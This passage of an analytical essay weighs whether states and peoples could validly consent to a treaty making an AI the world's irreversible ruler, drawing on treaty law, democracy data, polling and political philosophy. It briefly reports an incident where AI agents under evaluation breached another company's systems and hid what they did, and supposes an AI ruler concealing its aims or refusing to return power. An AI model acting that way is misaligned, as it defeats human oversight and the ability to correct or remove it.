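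The year's delay has not produced an agreement. The IMO's environment committee met again in London and finished on 4 December 2026 without voting on the framework. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports Dominguez's explanation that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to carry out. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker, partly because companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. Tonga objected that the outline merely postponed the main fights.

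American officials allegedly threatened delegates' families to stop a treaty. If they had done so to make governments accept one, Article 51 could have deprived that acceptance of legal effect. The five articles offer no remedy for a coerced refusal, since they concern only a state's consent to be bound. This is a serious gap for a treaty banning superintelligence, because a powerful state that wanted to keep building it could frighten others into staying out, and nobody could have their refusals annulled.

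### What a state would have to know

A state can give informed consent without complete knowledge, which no government ever has. Van Rooyen requires only that a state understand the essential facts and meaning of the agreement, and holds it responsible for finding out the rest unless another party deceives it. Others want more protection for poor countries, which may send a single delegate to talks where rich ones have teams of specialists. Libya asked for a favourable reading of its 1955 treaty with France because its negotiators had been less experienced than the French. Van Rooyen worries that excusing such states would treat them like children and, as with unfair bargains, discourage others from dealing with them. The second concern matters little for a treaty that hands the future to AI, because it might be the last treaty these states make.

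To give informed consent to a treaty that appoints an AI as ruler, a government would need to know what the AI is trying to achieve and whether it would keep those aims once nobody could correct it. The government would also need to know who had trained the AI, whether anyone could still secretly alter it, and what would realistically happen if the government refused.

Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, such as training methods, test results and records of failures, and most governments have to rely on what developers choose to disclose. But states can follow Van Rooyen's rule that they must inform themselves only if the information exists, and no developer can yet reliably establish the aims of a system much more capable than its examiners.

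A supporter of the treaty might answer that states can knowingly accept uncertainty. Members of the European Union gave its institutions power to make laws that nobody could list in advance, and van Rooyen considers that consent informed because the members knew what kind of power they were granting. But they also knew who would use it, and had seen governments and courts at work. If an AI had concealed its aims, the states would have been mistaken about the nature of the ruler they were appointing, as well as about its future decisions. Lefkowitz, whom van Rooyen quotes, doubts that consenting in deep ignorance is still a way of exercising control over one's life, since it begins to look like giving up control. Van Rooyen also holds that consent to an arrangement a person can never leave, such as slavery, is invalid however well informed it is, because it does not remain voluntary. Article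 2 of the handover treaty seems to create such an arrangement.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025 with 40 experts from all regions, could reduce the differences in knowledge between governments. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers subjects from the economy to human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

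In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, today's training can produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules they understand, and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

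A small country can use these assessments without employing any AI researchers. But the panel only assesses existing research and has no power to inspect a company's unreleased models. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) complains that the preliminary report defines AI with hardly any reference to the people who develop and train it. A government choosing an AI as ruler would need to know about those people, since they might be able to shape the AI's decisions. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel must balance scientific independence against political legitimacy. Governments will ignore its findings if they distrust it, but the findings will be worth little if governments can influence them.

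The panel's warnings could also make it harder for states to plead error if they ratified the handover treaty and then discovered that the system had deceived them. A state cannot plead error if the circumstances had put it on notice of a possible mistake, and since September 2026 every government has had a UN document explaining that AI agents may hide their goals.

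## Whether states speak for their peoples

A government can fully understand the handover treaty and ratify it without pressure even though most of its citizens oppose it. Some people have no recognised government to ratify it for them. Supporters of the treaty would present the agreement of every state as the agreement of humanity, so it matters which states are recognised and how closely each government's decision follows the wishes of its people.

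### The list of states

The Montreal Protocol's 198 parties are the 193 members of the United Nations, the European Union, the Cook Islands, Niue, Palestine and the Holy See. If each of the 198 had a veto, the Holy See would have the same power as India, although the Vatican has fewer than a thousand residents. Citizens of EU countries would be represented by two vetoes, their own country's and the EU's, while most other people would be represented by one.

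Taiwan has about 23 million people, an elected government and its own army, but only about a dozen states recognise it. Beijing would presumably say that China's ratification covered the island, which the People's Republic has never governed. Taiwan's own consent would be a strange thing to leave out of a treaty about AI, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. The treaty could borrow a formula from the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a "separate customs territory", allowing it to take part without anyone having to call it a state.

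More than a hundred UN members recognise Kosovo, but Serbia, Russia and China do not, and Kosovo is not a member. Serbia would claim to ratify on Kosovo's behalf. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, which the UN lists as a territory that does not yet govern itself. The UN set up a mission in 1991 to organise a vote on the territory's future, but no vote has been held.

A state can also be on the list while governments disagree about who speaks for it. After the Taliban seized Kabul in 2021, the UN General Assembly put off deciding whether their envoy or the fallen government's should have Afghanistan's seat. Some people belong to no state. The UN's refugee agency has counted about 4.4 million people who are stateless or whose nationality is unclear, and thinks the true number is higher. The country they live in might claim to act for everyone on its territory, but for many Rohingya that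 country was Myanmar, whose army drove more than 700,000 of them out in 2017.

Taiwan, Kosovo, Western Sahara and the known stateless add up to about 30 million people, less than half a per cent of humanity. An ordinary treaty could be acceptable without asking them. But supporters of the handover treaty want to say that everybody agreed, and they can't say that if nobody asked these people.

### Forty per cent everywhere

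The UN's projections for 2026 put the world's population at about 8.3 billion, of whom 2.9 billion, or 35 per cent, live in India and China. The 96 least populous UN members, about half the membership, have about 275 million people between them, a little over 3 per cent of the total and slightly fewer than Indonesia alone. Under a rule of one veto per state, these 96 states would together have 96 vetoes, while India and China would have two.

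Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in every country oppose the handover treaty, and that every government does what its majority wants. Every state would then ratify the treaty, even though about 3.3 billion people oppose it (if children divide as adults do).

Elected parliaments can approve a treaty that most voters oppose. Where voters elect one legislator per district and a bare majority of legislators can approve a treaty, its supporters need just over half the votes in just over half the districts, which is little more than a quarter of all the votes. If every country worked like this, every parliament could approve the treaty even if nearly three quarters of the world's voters chose candidates who opposed it. This is the extreme case, since it requires every voter in the remaining districts to choose a candidate who opposed the treaty.

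Opponents' power to stop the treaty depends on where they live. If 3.3 billion opponents were spread evenly across the world's population, they would be a minority in every country and could not stop it, but a few thousand voters in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants, could.

Opposition would vary between countries. If national levels averaged 40 per cent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about 16 per cent of countries, or some 31 of the UN's 193 members, would have a majority against the treaty. The treaty would fail if even one of those governments followed its majority. Universal ratification would therefore be fairly good evidence of majority support in each country, but only if governments follow their majorities.

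Overriding a minority of 40 per cent can be acceptable. Democracies do it all the time, and the losers put up with it partly because they can win the next election and repeal the law. Under Article 2, winning a later election would not let them reverse the decision.

### How governments ratify

Countries differ a great deal in how much say their people have over a treaty.

| Who decides | Example | Who can stop ratification at home |
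|---|---|---|
| The executive alone | Saudi Arabia, where the king approves treaties by royal decree | Nobody outside the government |
| The executive, unless parliament objects | The United Kingdom, which lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days | The House of Commons, by voting against it repeatedly |
| A legislative majority | Germany, where important political treaties need a federal law | A majority of the Bundestag |
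| A supermajority | The United States, where two thirds of the senators present must approve | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |
| The voters | Switzerland, for joining a supranational community or a collective security organisation | A majority of voters, or half the cantons |

The American rule looks the most demanding of the parliamentary ones, and it has stopped treaties such as the nuclear test ban, which the Senate rejected by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. But each American state has two senators, so the 17 least populous states, with about 7 per cent of Americans, could block a treaty, and senators from states with less than a third of the population could approve one. The president also partly decides how much control the public gets, because he or she can avoid the Senate by treating an international commitment as an executive agreement, as the United States did when it joined the Minamata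 Convention on mercury in 2013.

Referendums give voters the most direct control, but the government decides what happens if they vote no. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008, with 53 per cent against. The government obtained some assurances from the other members and held a second referendum in October 2009. This time 67 per cent voted in favour, and there was no third vote. Ireland's approach was defensible because the assurances answered some of the voters' objections and a member can leave the Union. A government could also repeat a referendum on the handover treaty until it passed, but that result would be final.

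### Six billion people under autocracy

Most people live in countries where none of these controls works as it should. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Its figures come from V-Dem, a research project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. The autocracies contain 6 billion people, or 74 per cent of the world's population, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the national government, contain 28 per cent, slightly more than all the democracies together. Only 7 per cent of people live in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the executive.

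These numbers depend heavily on how India is classified. Our World in Data, using V-Dem's classification, estimates that 2.2 billion people had democratic rights in 2025, down from 3.9 billion in 2016. Most of the fall comes from reclassifying India, with its 1.4 billion people, as an autocracy. That label is disputable, because India's ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election, which seldom happens in autocracies. If India counted as a democracy, the share of people living under autocracy would fall to about 56 per cent, still a majority.

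Christiano wants consenting states to be highly representative, and Besson gives only democratic states the power to refuse. If only democracies' ratifications counted, they would come from countries with about a quarter of the world's people, by V-Dem's count, or 7 per cent if only liberal democracies are representative enough.

Some states lack free expression as well as elections. Nord and colleagues found that freedom of expression was declining in 44 countries in 2025, and that censoring the media was the most common tactic of governments that were becoming more autocratic. A referendum on the handover treaty would be poor evidence of public consent in a country where no newspaper could print the case against the treaty.

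### Can an unaccountable government consent?

Philosophers disagree about whether a people needs democracy to have a say. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that liberal societies should accept some undemocratic ones as equal members of international society. He calls such a society "decent" if it has no aggressive aims, respects basic human rights, and has a legal system that its judges sincerely believe serves the common good. It must also consult its members through the groups they belong to, which can object and must get a serious answer from officials. His example is Kazanistan, an invented Muslim country where only Muslims may hold the highest offices, but people of other religions may worship freely and have their own representatives in the consultation.

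If Kazanistan's rulers consulted every group about the handover treaty, answered the objections and then ratified it, Rawls's theory would give some reason to treat the decision as the people's own. But the theory doesn't cover most of the 92 autocracies. Rawls excluded "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate human rights, and "benevolent absolutisms", which respect most human rights but give their people no meaningful part in political decisions.

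Rawls's reasons for tolerance also count against the treaty. He argues that liberal societies should respect Kazanistan because its people run their affairs through their own institutions. Under Article 1 the groups could still be heard, but no official who answered them would have the final say. Rawls's argument protects a people's way of governing itself, so it is a poor basis for a decision to end that self-government.

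In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge attacks the idea that whoever controls a country may make commitments on its behalf. He compares a group that overpowers the guards of a warehouse with one that seizes a government. The first group can pass the goods to a buyer, but the buyer does not come to own them, because the thieves never did. A junta that sells a country's oil, by contrast, gives the buyer a title that courts around the world will protect. Pogge thinks this rule encourages coups. The general who sold the fishing grounds in the earlier example relied on the same rule, and a general who ratified the handover treaty would be using it to give away much more than fishing grounds.

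Butt (2009), in *‘Victors’ Justice’?*, describes the philosopher A. John Simmons's stricter view that a state has a right to obedience only from people who have actually consented to it. No existing state meets this standard, so none has the authority to make treaties that bind its citizens. This argument would invalidate Denmark's ratification as well as North Korea's, which makes it awkward for anyone who thinks democracy matters.

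Butt distinguishes "thin" legitimacy, which a system of law has if officials may justifiably impose it, from "thick" legitimacy, which also requires that the people under it have a duty to obey. A state may be justified in punishing drivers who break a traffic rule even if a driver on an empty road does nothing wrong by ignoring it. An AI ruler could likewise have only thin legitimacy, if its enforcement of the law prevented enough harm to be justified but the people under it had no duty to obey. Supporters of the treaty need the AI to have thick legitimacy, and a government can't provide that by ratifying the treaty if its own people have no duty to obey it.

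A reasonable position lies between Simmons's view and the legal rule that any effective government can commit its country. An agent may have the authority for one act but not for another, as when the manager of a block of flats may order repairs but not sell the building. North Korea's membership of the Universal Postal Union seems to wrong no one, since the letters arrive and a later government could leave. But a government that can join a postal union for its people doesn't thereby have the authority to give away their future.

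### A dictator's veto

A supporter of unanimity might accept all this and reply that an unelected government can still protect its people by refusing. This is partly right, because refusing takes less authority than consenting. A babysitter may turn away a stranger who wants to take the children for a drive, but may not put them up for adoption. If a government with no right to speak for its people refuses to ratify the handover treaty, the people keep whatever rights they had. On this reasoning, Besson is too quick to disregard the refusals of undemocratic states.

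Dictators also have a strong motive to refuse, since Article 1 would take away their power along with everyone else's. Rulers who have jailed rivals to stay in office are unlikely to give up power to an AI for the public's benefit.

A ruler who refused to hand the future to AI would be protecting the office rather than the people. An old ruler with no heir might consent in exchange for a palace, a pension and immunity from prosecution. A refusal could also harm the people. Prisoners in a labour camp might have good reason to prefer an AI to their present government, and their ruler's refusal would keep them in the camp.

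Giving every government a veto, even the bad ones, makes a handover harder, and that may be a good reason to keep the veto. But when a government ratifies a handover it could have refused, this is evidence only that its rulers did not object, not that its people agreed. Similarly, if a babysitter has the right to turn a stranger away but lets the stranger in, that does not mean the parents have agreed.

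### Consent below the state

International law has one rule for seeking consent from peoples themselves rather than from the governments over them. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own representatives, to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. *Free* means without coercion or manipulation. *Prior* means well before the decision, with enough time for the people to deliberate in their own way. A UN expert workshop in 2005 said that *informed* consent requires knowing such things as a project's size, pace and reversibility.

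A treaty handing the future to AI would affect indigenous peoples. A state that strictly followed the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples would have to seek the consent of each one on its territory before ratifying, and tell each one that the decision was irreversible. The UN estimates that there are about 476 million indigenous people, nearly 6 per cent of humanity, in some 5,000 distinct groups. Even if each group independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 5,000 would agree would be below 1 per cent.

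The rule is weaker than its name suggests. The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The four opponents, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, later endorsed it, but it is not a treaty and does not bind states by itself. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 (1989) does bind its parties, but there are only about two dozen, and for most purposes it requires consultation aimed at agreement, not agreement itself. Many governments insist that even the declaration gives nobody a veto. The firmest rules concern particular acts, such as relocating a community. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent, not just consultation, for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

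It can be hard to say who gives consent for an indigenous people. Governments often decide which groups count as indigenous, and mining companies have sometimes sought out a chief who would agree. The consent requirement also has a special justification, since colonial powers took these peoples' land without asking and the states that succeeded them often did the same. A farmer in Kansas or a shopkeeper in Lagos has no equivalent right. But if a community must agree before a government floods its valley, it seems odd that a government could hand that community's entire future to AI just by signing an agreement.

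### Asking the public

No published survey appears to have covered anything like the handover treaty. The closest evidence is polling on superintelligence, nearly all of it from two countries. In August 2025, Ready Research's database of survey questions, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, contained five on banning superintelligence, all from one country. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but describes the data in most countries as sparse.

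The British figures come from a YouGov poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported the poll. The American figures come from two surveys by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The firm published the first as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette Insights, 2025), and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the second.

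| Country and date | Sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, January 2025 | 2,344 adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| United States, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | "Superhuman AI", far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% would never develop it; another 34% only once it was confirmed safe and controllable |
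| United States, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion | 58% oppose companies building it |

These results show majority opposition to building superintelligence now, but not to ever building it. More than half of the 64 per cent in the 2025 survey would accept it once it was shown to be safe. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, likewise found that most preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules.

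One item in the 2025 survey comes closer to asking about a handover. In it, 65 per cent of respondents said the possibility that superhuman AI would replace human decision-making was a good reason not to develop the technology. That view was held by 75 per cent of those who knew most about current AI and 49 per cent of those who knew least. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in another poll, in October 2026, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. If American senators followed public opinion, it is hard to see how they could approve Article 1.

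Surveys that cover more countries use vaguer questions. A Politico poll of September 2026 covered the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France and Spain. Between 45 and 51 per cent in each country said that AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted more powerful models for their benefits, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. The six countries contain about 8 per cent of the world's people. In a wider Gallup survey, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to Chalfant (2026), *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. People can feel positive about AI and still not want to be ruled by it, but the result is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American worries.

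People also differ in how much they trust their governments to handle AI. A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries (2025) found that a median of 55 per cent of respondents trusted their own country to regulate it. In the United States, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. People who doubt that their government can regulate AI are unlikely to have authorised it to appoint an AI as ruler.

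The best-known demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The first signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the American nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

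The statement makes public support a condition separate from expert approval, and it does not mention governments. Every state could therefore ratify a treaty that lacks the required public support. If 40 per cent of people in every country were opposed, a signatory of the statement could reasonably say that the buy-in was not strong.

But the statement sets no threshold, and it doesn't say whether it means each country's public or the world's. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said at the launch that the companies had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." But the Bryson Gillette survey that the institute released covered 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Nobody has put the question to comparable samples in India and China, and respondents in China might not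 feel safe giving an answer that the government disliked.

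## What states cannot sign away

Even if every government ratified the handover treaty freely, with full information and with most of its people in favour, the treaty might still fail because of its content. International law has a few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement, and an older tradition in philosophy holds that a people cannot permanently give away its freedom.

### Void from the start

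Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if, when states conclude it, it conflicts with a peremptory norm of general international law. The official British text, in the foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO 1980), defines a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*) as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. Only a later norm of the same rank can change it. An agreement between two states to enslave the population of a third would therefore be void, even if both parliaments had approved it.

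The convention names no peremptory norms. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, provides guidance in its *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022). A norm qualifies once a "very large and representative majority" of states accepts it as peremptory, so a handful of objectors cannot prevent it. An annex lists eight examples: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid; the basic rules of humanitarian law; and the right of self-determination. In its commentary, in *Identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms of general international law* (2022), the commission acknowledges that it did not apply its own test in compiling the list. It collected norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work, and left the list open.

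If Article 1 of the handover treaty broke one of these norms, the whole treaty would be void, because the commission's guidance does not let states keep the remaining articles. The parties would also have to undo, as far as possible, anything done in reliance on Article 1. In practice that would depend on the AI giving its authority back, so the rule is much more useful before the last state ratifies. Until then, the UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which a reluctant government could cite.

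### A people's right to decide

Under the shared first article of the two 1966 UN human rights covenants, all peoples have the right to determine their political status freely. The International Court of Justice (2024), in its advisory opinion on the Palestinian territory, placed this right in both the UN Charter and customary law. It also held that an occupation cannot transfer sovereignty to the occupier, and that the length of an occupation does not change its legal status.

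The case against the handover treaty is that the AI would make the final decision on every constitution and border, leaving peoples nothing to determine. The right of self-determination also belongs to peoples, but the treaty requires only the consent of governments. When the UN General Assembly set out in 1960 how colonies could achieve self-government, it allowed a territory to merge with an existing state only after an informed and democratic vote by all adults. A territory could also choose free association with another state, as the Cook Islands did with New Zealand in 1965, but its people had to remain free to change that status later. The handover treaty meets neither standard, because a government can ratify it without a popular vote and Article 2 forbids anyone to leave.

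Supporters can answer that a right to decide must include the right to make an unusual decision. In 1970 the General Assembly added "any other political status freely determined by a people" to the acceptable outcomes of self-determination. If a nation chose an AI ruler in a fair referendum, outsiders who declared the choice void would be overruling that nation in the name of its own right to choose. Peoples have also exercised this right by giving up their separate statehood. East Germany's first freely elected parliament voted in August 1990 to join West Germany, with no provision for leaving again.

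It is also uncertain how much of the right to self-determination is peremptory. Arcari (2024), in *Divisive Jus Cogens Reloaded*, notes that the court called the right peremptory only "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". Of the 86 states that commented on the commission's draft, five questioned the right's peremptory status: Israel, the United States, Estonia, the United Kingdom and Morocco. Judge Dire Tladi thought five objectors were too few to matter. Arcari is less sure, because a majority that excludes them may not be representative. *Separate opinion of Judge Gómez Robledo* (2024) extends the peremptory rule beyond unlawful occupation to foreign domination.

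An AI appointed by every state would not be a foreign occupier in any ordinary sense, but it would look much more like one if a single country's company had built it and could still secretly steer it. A handover based only on ratification by governments would probably violate self-determination, though a court could plausibly find that it did not violate the peremptory part of that right. The objection would mostly disappear if the treaty instead required every people to approve the handover by referendum and allowed them to reverse it.

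### The right to life

The International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms leaves out the right to life, an omission that The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* calls extraordinary. The omission is weak evidence that the right is not peremptory, because the list is not exhaustive, states may not suspend the right even in an emergency, and the UN's Human Rights Committee has treated it as peremptory.

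It is harder to show that the handover treaty would violate the right, because Article 1 doesn't order anyone's death. States expose people to deadly risks whenever they license cars or keep nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, so it might well hesitate over a treaty that only created a risk.

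A large enough risk might support the objection that handing the future to an AI violates the right to life. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance that the AI kills everyone amounts to 83 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. A supporter would reply that about 60 million people die every year anyway, many of them from diseases that a capable AI might cure. This objection therefore depends on evidence about the particular system, whereas the objection from self-determination would apply even to an AI that everyone knew to be harmless.

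### Could all states change the rule?

States can change peremptory norms, so they might be able to remove one that forbids the handover. Kleinlein's *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)* recounts that the International Law Commission, while drafting the Vienna Convention, expected such changes to come mostly through a general multilateral treaty. If every state ratified the handover treaty, it would be as general as a treaty can be, and its supporters could argue that the ratifications show states no longer accept any norm against it.

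Under Article 53, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it, so states can't use a new treaty to replace a norm that still stands. Kleinlein quotes a scholar who finds this requirement "totally unrealistic", since states often change the law between them by making new agreements that contradict old ones. But states might avoid the problem by first ceasing to regard the norm as peremptory, which would make it an ordinary rule that a treaty can override. Kleinlein favours a presumption against change because these norms protect a society's most basic values, which societies seldom reverse quickly.

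Unanimous governments would be well placed to overcome a presumption, though. Peremptory norms stop a few states from making a monstrous agreement against the wishes of the rest, but they protect peoples much less when all governments want the same thing.

New peremptory norms can also appear, and under Article 64 they end any existing treaty that conflicts with them. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised one against conduct that irreversibly damages the ecosystems on which life depends. Everyday Human Rights' *Above Every Treaty* describes this as the first such finding by an international court and notes that three judges, including the court's president, dissented. A court could reason similarly about an irreversible loss of human control, but its judges would be unlikely to agree, given the split over ecosystems.

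### Giving away what one does not own

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued in 1625 that if a man may make himself a slave, a whole people may submit itself to a king. The handover treaty applies the same idea to all peoples at once. John Locke rejected it in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can give another person more power than they have themselves.
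2. Nobody has absolute power over their own life.
3. So nobody can put themselves under another's absolute power.
4. A legislature has only the power that the people gave it, so it cannot put them under absolute power either.

Locke added that a people appoints a legislature to make laws, and that the legislature has no authority to appoint other lawmakers. He also argued that rulers who hand their people over to the rule of a foreign power dissolve their government, and that the people may then set up a new one. By this reasoning, governments that ratified the handover treaty would lose their authority without giving the AI any.

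The second step is the weak one because it relies on Locke's belief that human beings are God's property and may not destroy themselves. Someone who thinks adults own their lives may conclude that they can also risk them. Only the point about legislatures would then remain, and a referendum could presumably answer it.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's objection in *The Social Contract* (1762) does not depend on God. He argued that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people by that promise, because it gives up the will it would need to hold its master to anything. Even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free. Rousseau concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, in which case it would no longer be arbitrary.

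That suggests repairing the handover treaty by replacing Article 2 with a world vote every 25 years. But the vote would matter only if the AI could be relied on to step down after losing.

### Alaska and Newfoundland

The usual reply to Rousseau is that states bind their descendants all the time. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million without consulting the people who lived there, and no later Russian government has had a right to buy it back. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot escape a treaty that fixes a boundary by arguing that circumstances have changed. Governments also borrow money that their citizens' grandchildren will repay. Germany's constitution permanently forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, binding future Germans in order to protect their freedom.

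Thomas Jefferson took the opposite view seriously. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he calculated from mortality tables that one generation gives way to the next in about 19 years, and proposed that laws and public debts should expire after that time. Hardly any government has tried this, for good reason. Few people would make a 30-year loan to a country whose debts expired after 19 years, or settle near a border that lapsed as often.

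So Rousseau's principle needs narrowing. A generation may leave its successors with fixed borders, debts and alliances as long as they can still govern themselves within those limits. When Russia sold Alaska in 1867, later generations of Russians lost the territory but could still form a government of their own.

Newfoundland is a closer parallel to the handover. It was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, and by 1933 it was close to bankruptcy. Its legislature voted to suspend itself, and from February 1934 a governor and six commissioners, all appointed by Britain, ran the country. Newfoundlanders elected no legislature for the next 15 years. The arrangement was supposed to last until the country could support itself again. In 1948 Newfoundlanders voted in two referendums on what should follow, and narrowly chose to join Canada.

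An elected legislature can hand its powers to rulers whom nobody can vote out, as Newfoundland's did, and people may accept this in a crisis. But Newfoundland's commissioners answered to a British government that was willing to give the powers up. Newfoundlanders could not have taken their powers back so peacefully from a ruler that wanted to stay, and the handover treaty does not require the AI to be willing to give up its powers.

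### People not yet born

About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, within about 40 years of the handover, roughly half of all people alive would have been born after it, and eventually everyone would have been. None of them would have had a vote on the decision, and Article 2 would prevent them from undoing it.

Several texts give future generations some standing. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of human rights experts adopted in February 2023, treat people who do not yet exist but will exist as holders of human rights. A 1997 UNESCO declaration is more relevant to a handover to AI, because it asks states to make every effort to ensure that future generations have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems. But the experts do not speak for states, and the declaration is not binding.

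In its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of July 2025, the International Court of Justice described people now alive as trustees who should pass on decent living conditions, and said states must consider later generations' interests when they make policy. But it used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules, not as a separate source of obligations. A government could satisfy that standard by showing it had thought carefully about future people before it ratified a treaty.

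Future people also raise the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, because a child conceived a month later is a different child. A handover would change where people live and work, so after a few generations probably nobody alive would have existed without it. A woman born in 2150 under the AI's rule might have a life that is worth living but less free than ours. She couldn't complain that the treaty made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born.

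Parfit held that such choices can still make an outcome worse, because the people in it live worse lives than other people would have lived in their place, even if nobody has a personal complaint. This is a reason to avoid a bad handover, but it does not show that the treaty violated the woman's rights.

A case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka suggests that future people may have a complaint against a handover to AI even if they would not have existed without it. A couple who want no children accept $50,000 from a slave owner to have a child who will be the owner's slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the bargain the child would not exist. Most people still think the parents wronged the child, because nobody may bring a person into the world as someone else's property. If being born under an AI's rule violates a similar right, a handover could wrong future people without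 leaving any of them worse off. But an AI's subjects might not resemble slaves closely enough for this argument to work, especially if the AI mostly left them alone.

The puzzle does not affect the roughly 2.4 billion people who are under 18 today. They can't vote either, but they already exist, so the treaty could make them better or worse off. If the AI used its authority to let humanity die out, however, there would be no later human beings to wrong, so the complaint on behalf of future people would not apply to the outcome many would find worst.

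Supporters of a handover also reply that present people can't avoid choosing for future ones, because refusing the treaty is a choice too. Refusal determines who will exist just as surely as signing does, and it may leave them a world with more disease and more wars. Someone born in 2150 into the ruins of a nuclear war could not complain of the refusal, just as the woman under the AI could not complain of the treaty, because neither would otherwise have existed.

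Still, a later generation could reverse a refusal but not a handover, which is a good reason to wait unless waiting is very dangerous.

### How states leave treaties

A state can leave an ordinary treaty in several ways under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 lets it leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no terms on leaving, then under Article 56 states must stay unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state using this exception must give at least 12 months' notice. The handover treaty explicitly bans withdrawal, so Article 56 would not help.

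Under Article 62, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Courts apply this strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to release Hungary from a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, although communism had since collapsed in both countries and Czechoslovakia had split in two. If an AI ruler turned cruel, the parties would have trouble calling this unforeseen, since governments and scientists have been warning of it for years.

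Even a successful claim might change little. When a treaty ends, Article 70 releases the parties from further duties but leaves in place the legal situation they created by carrying it out. A handover may need to be carried out only once, so ending the treaty afterward might not undo it.

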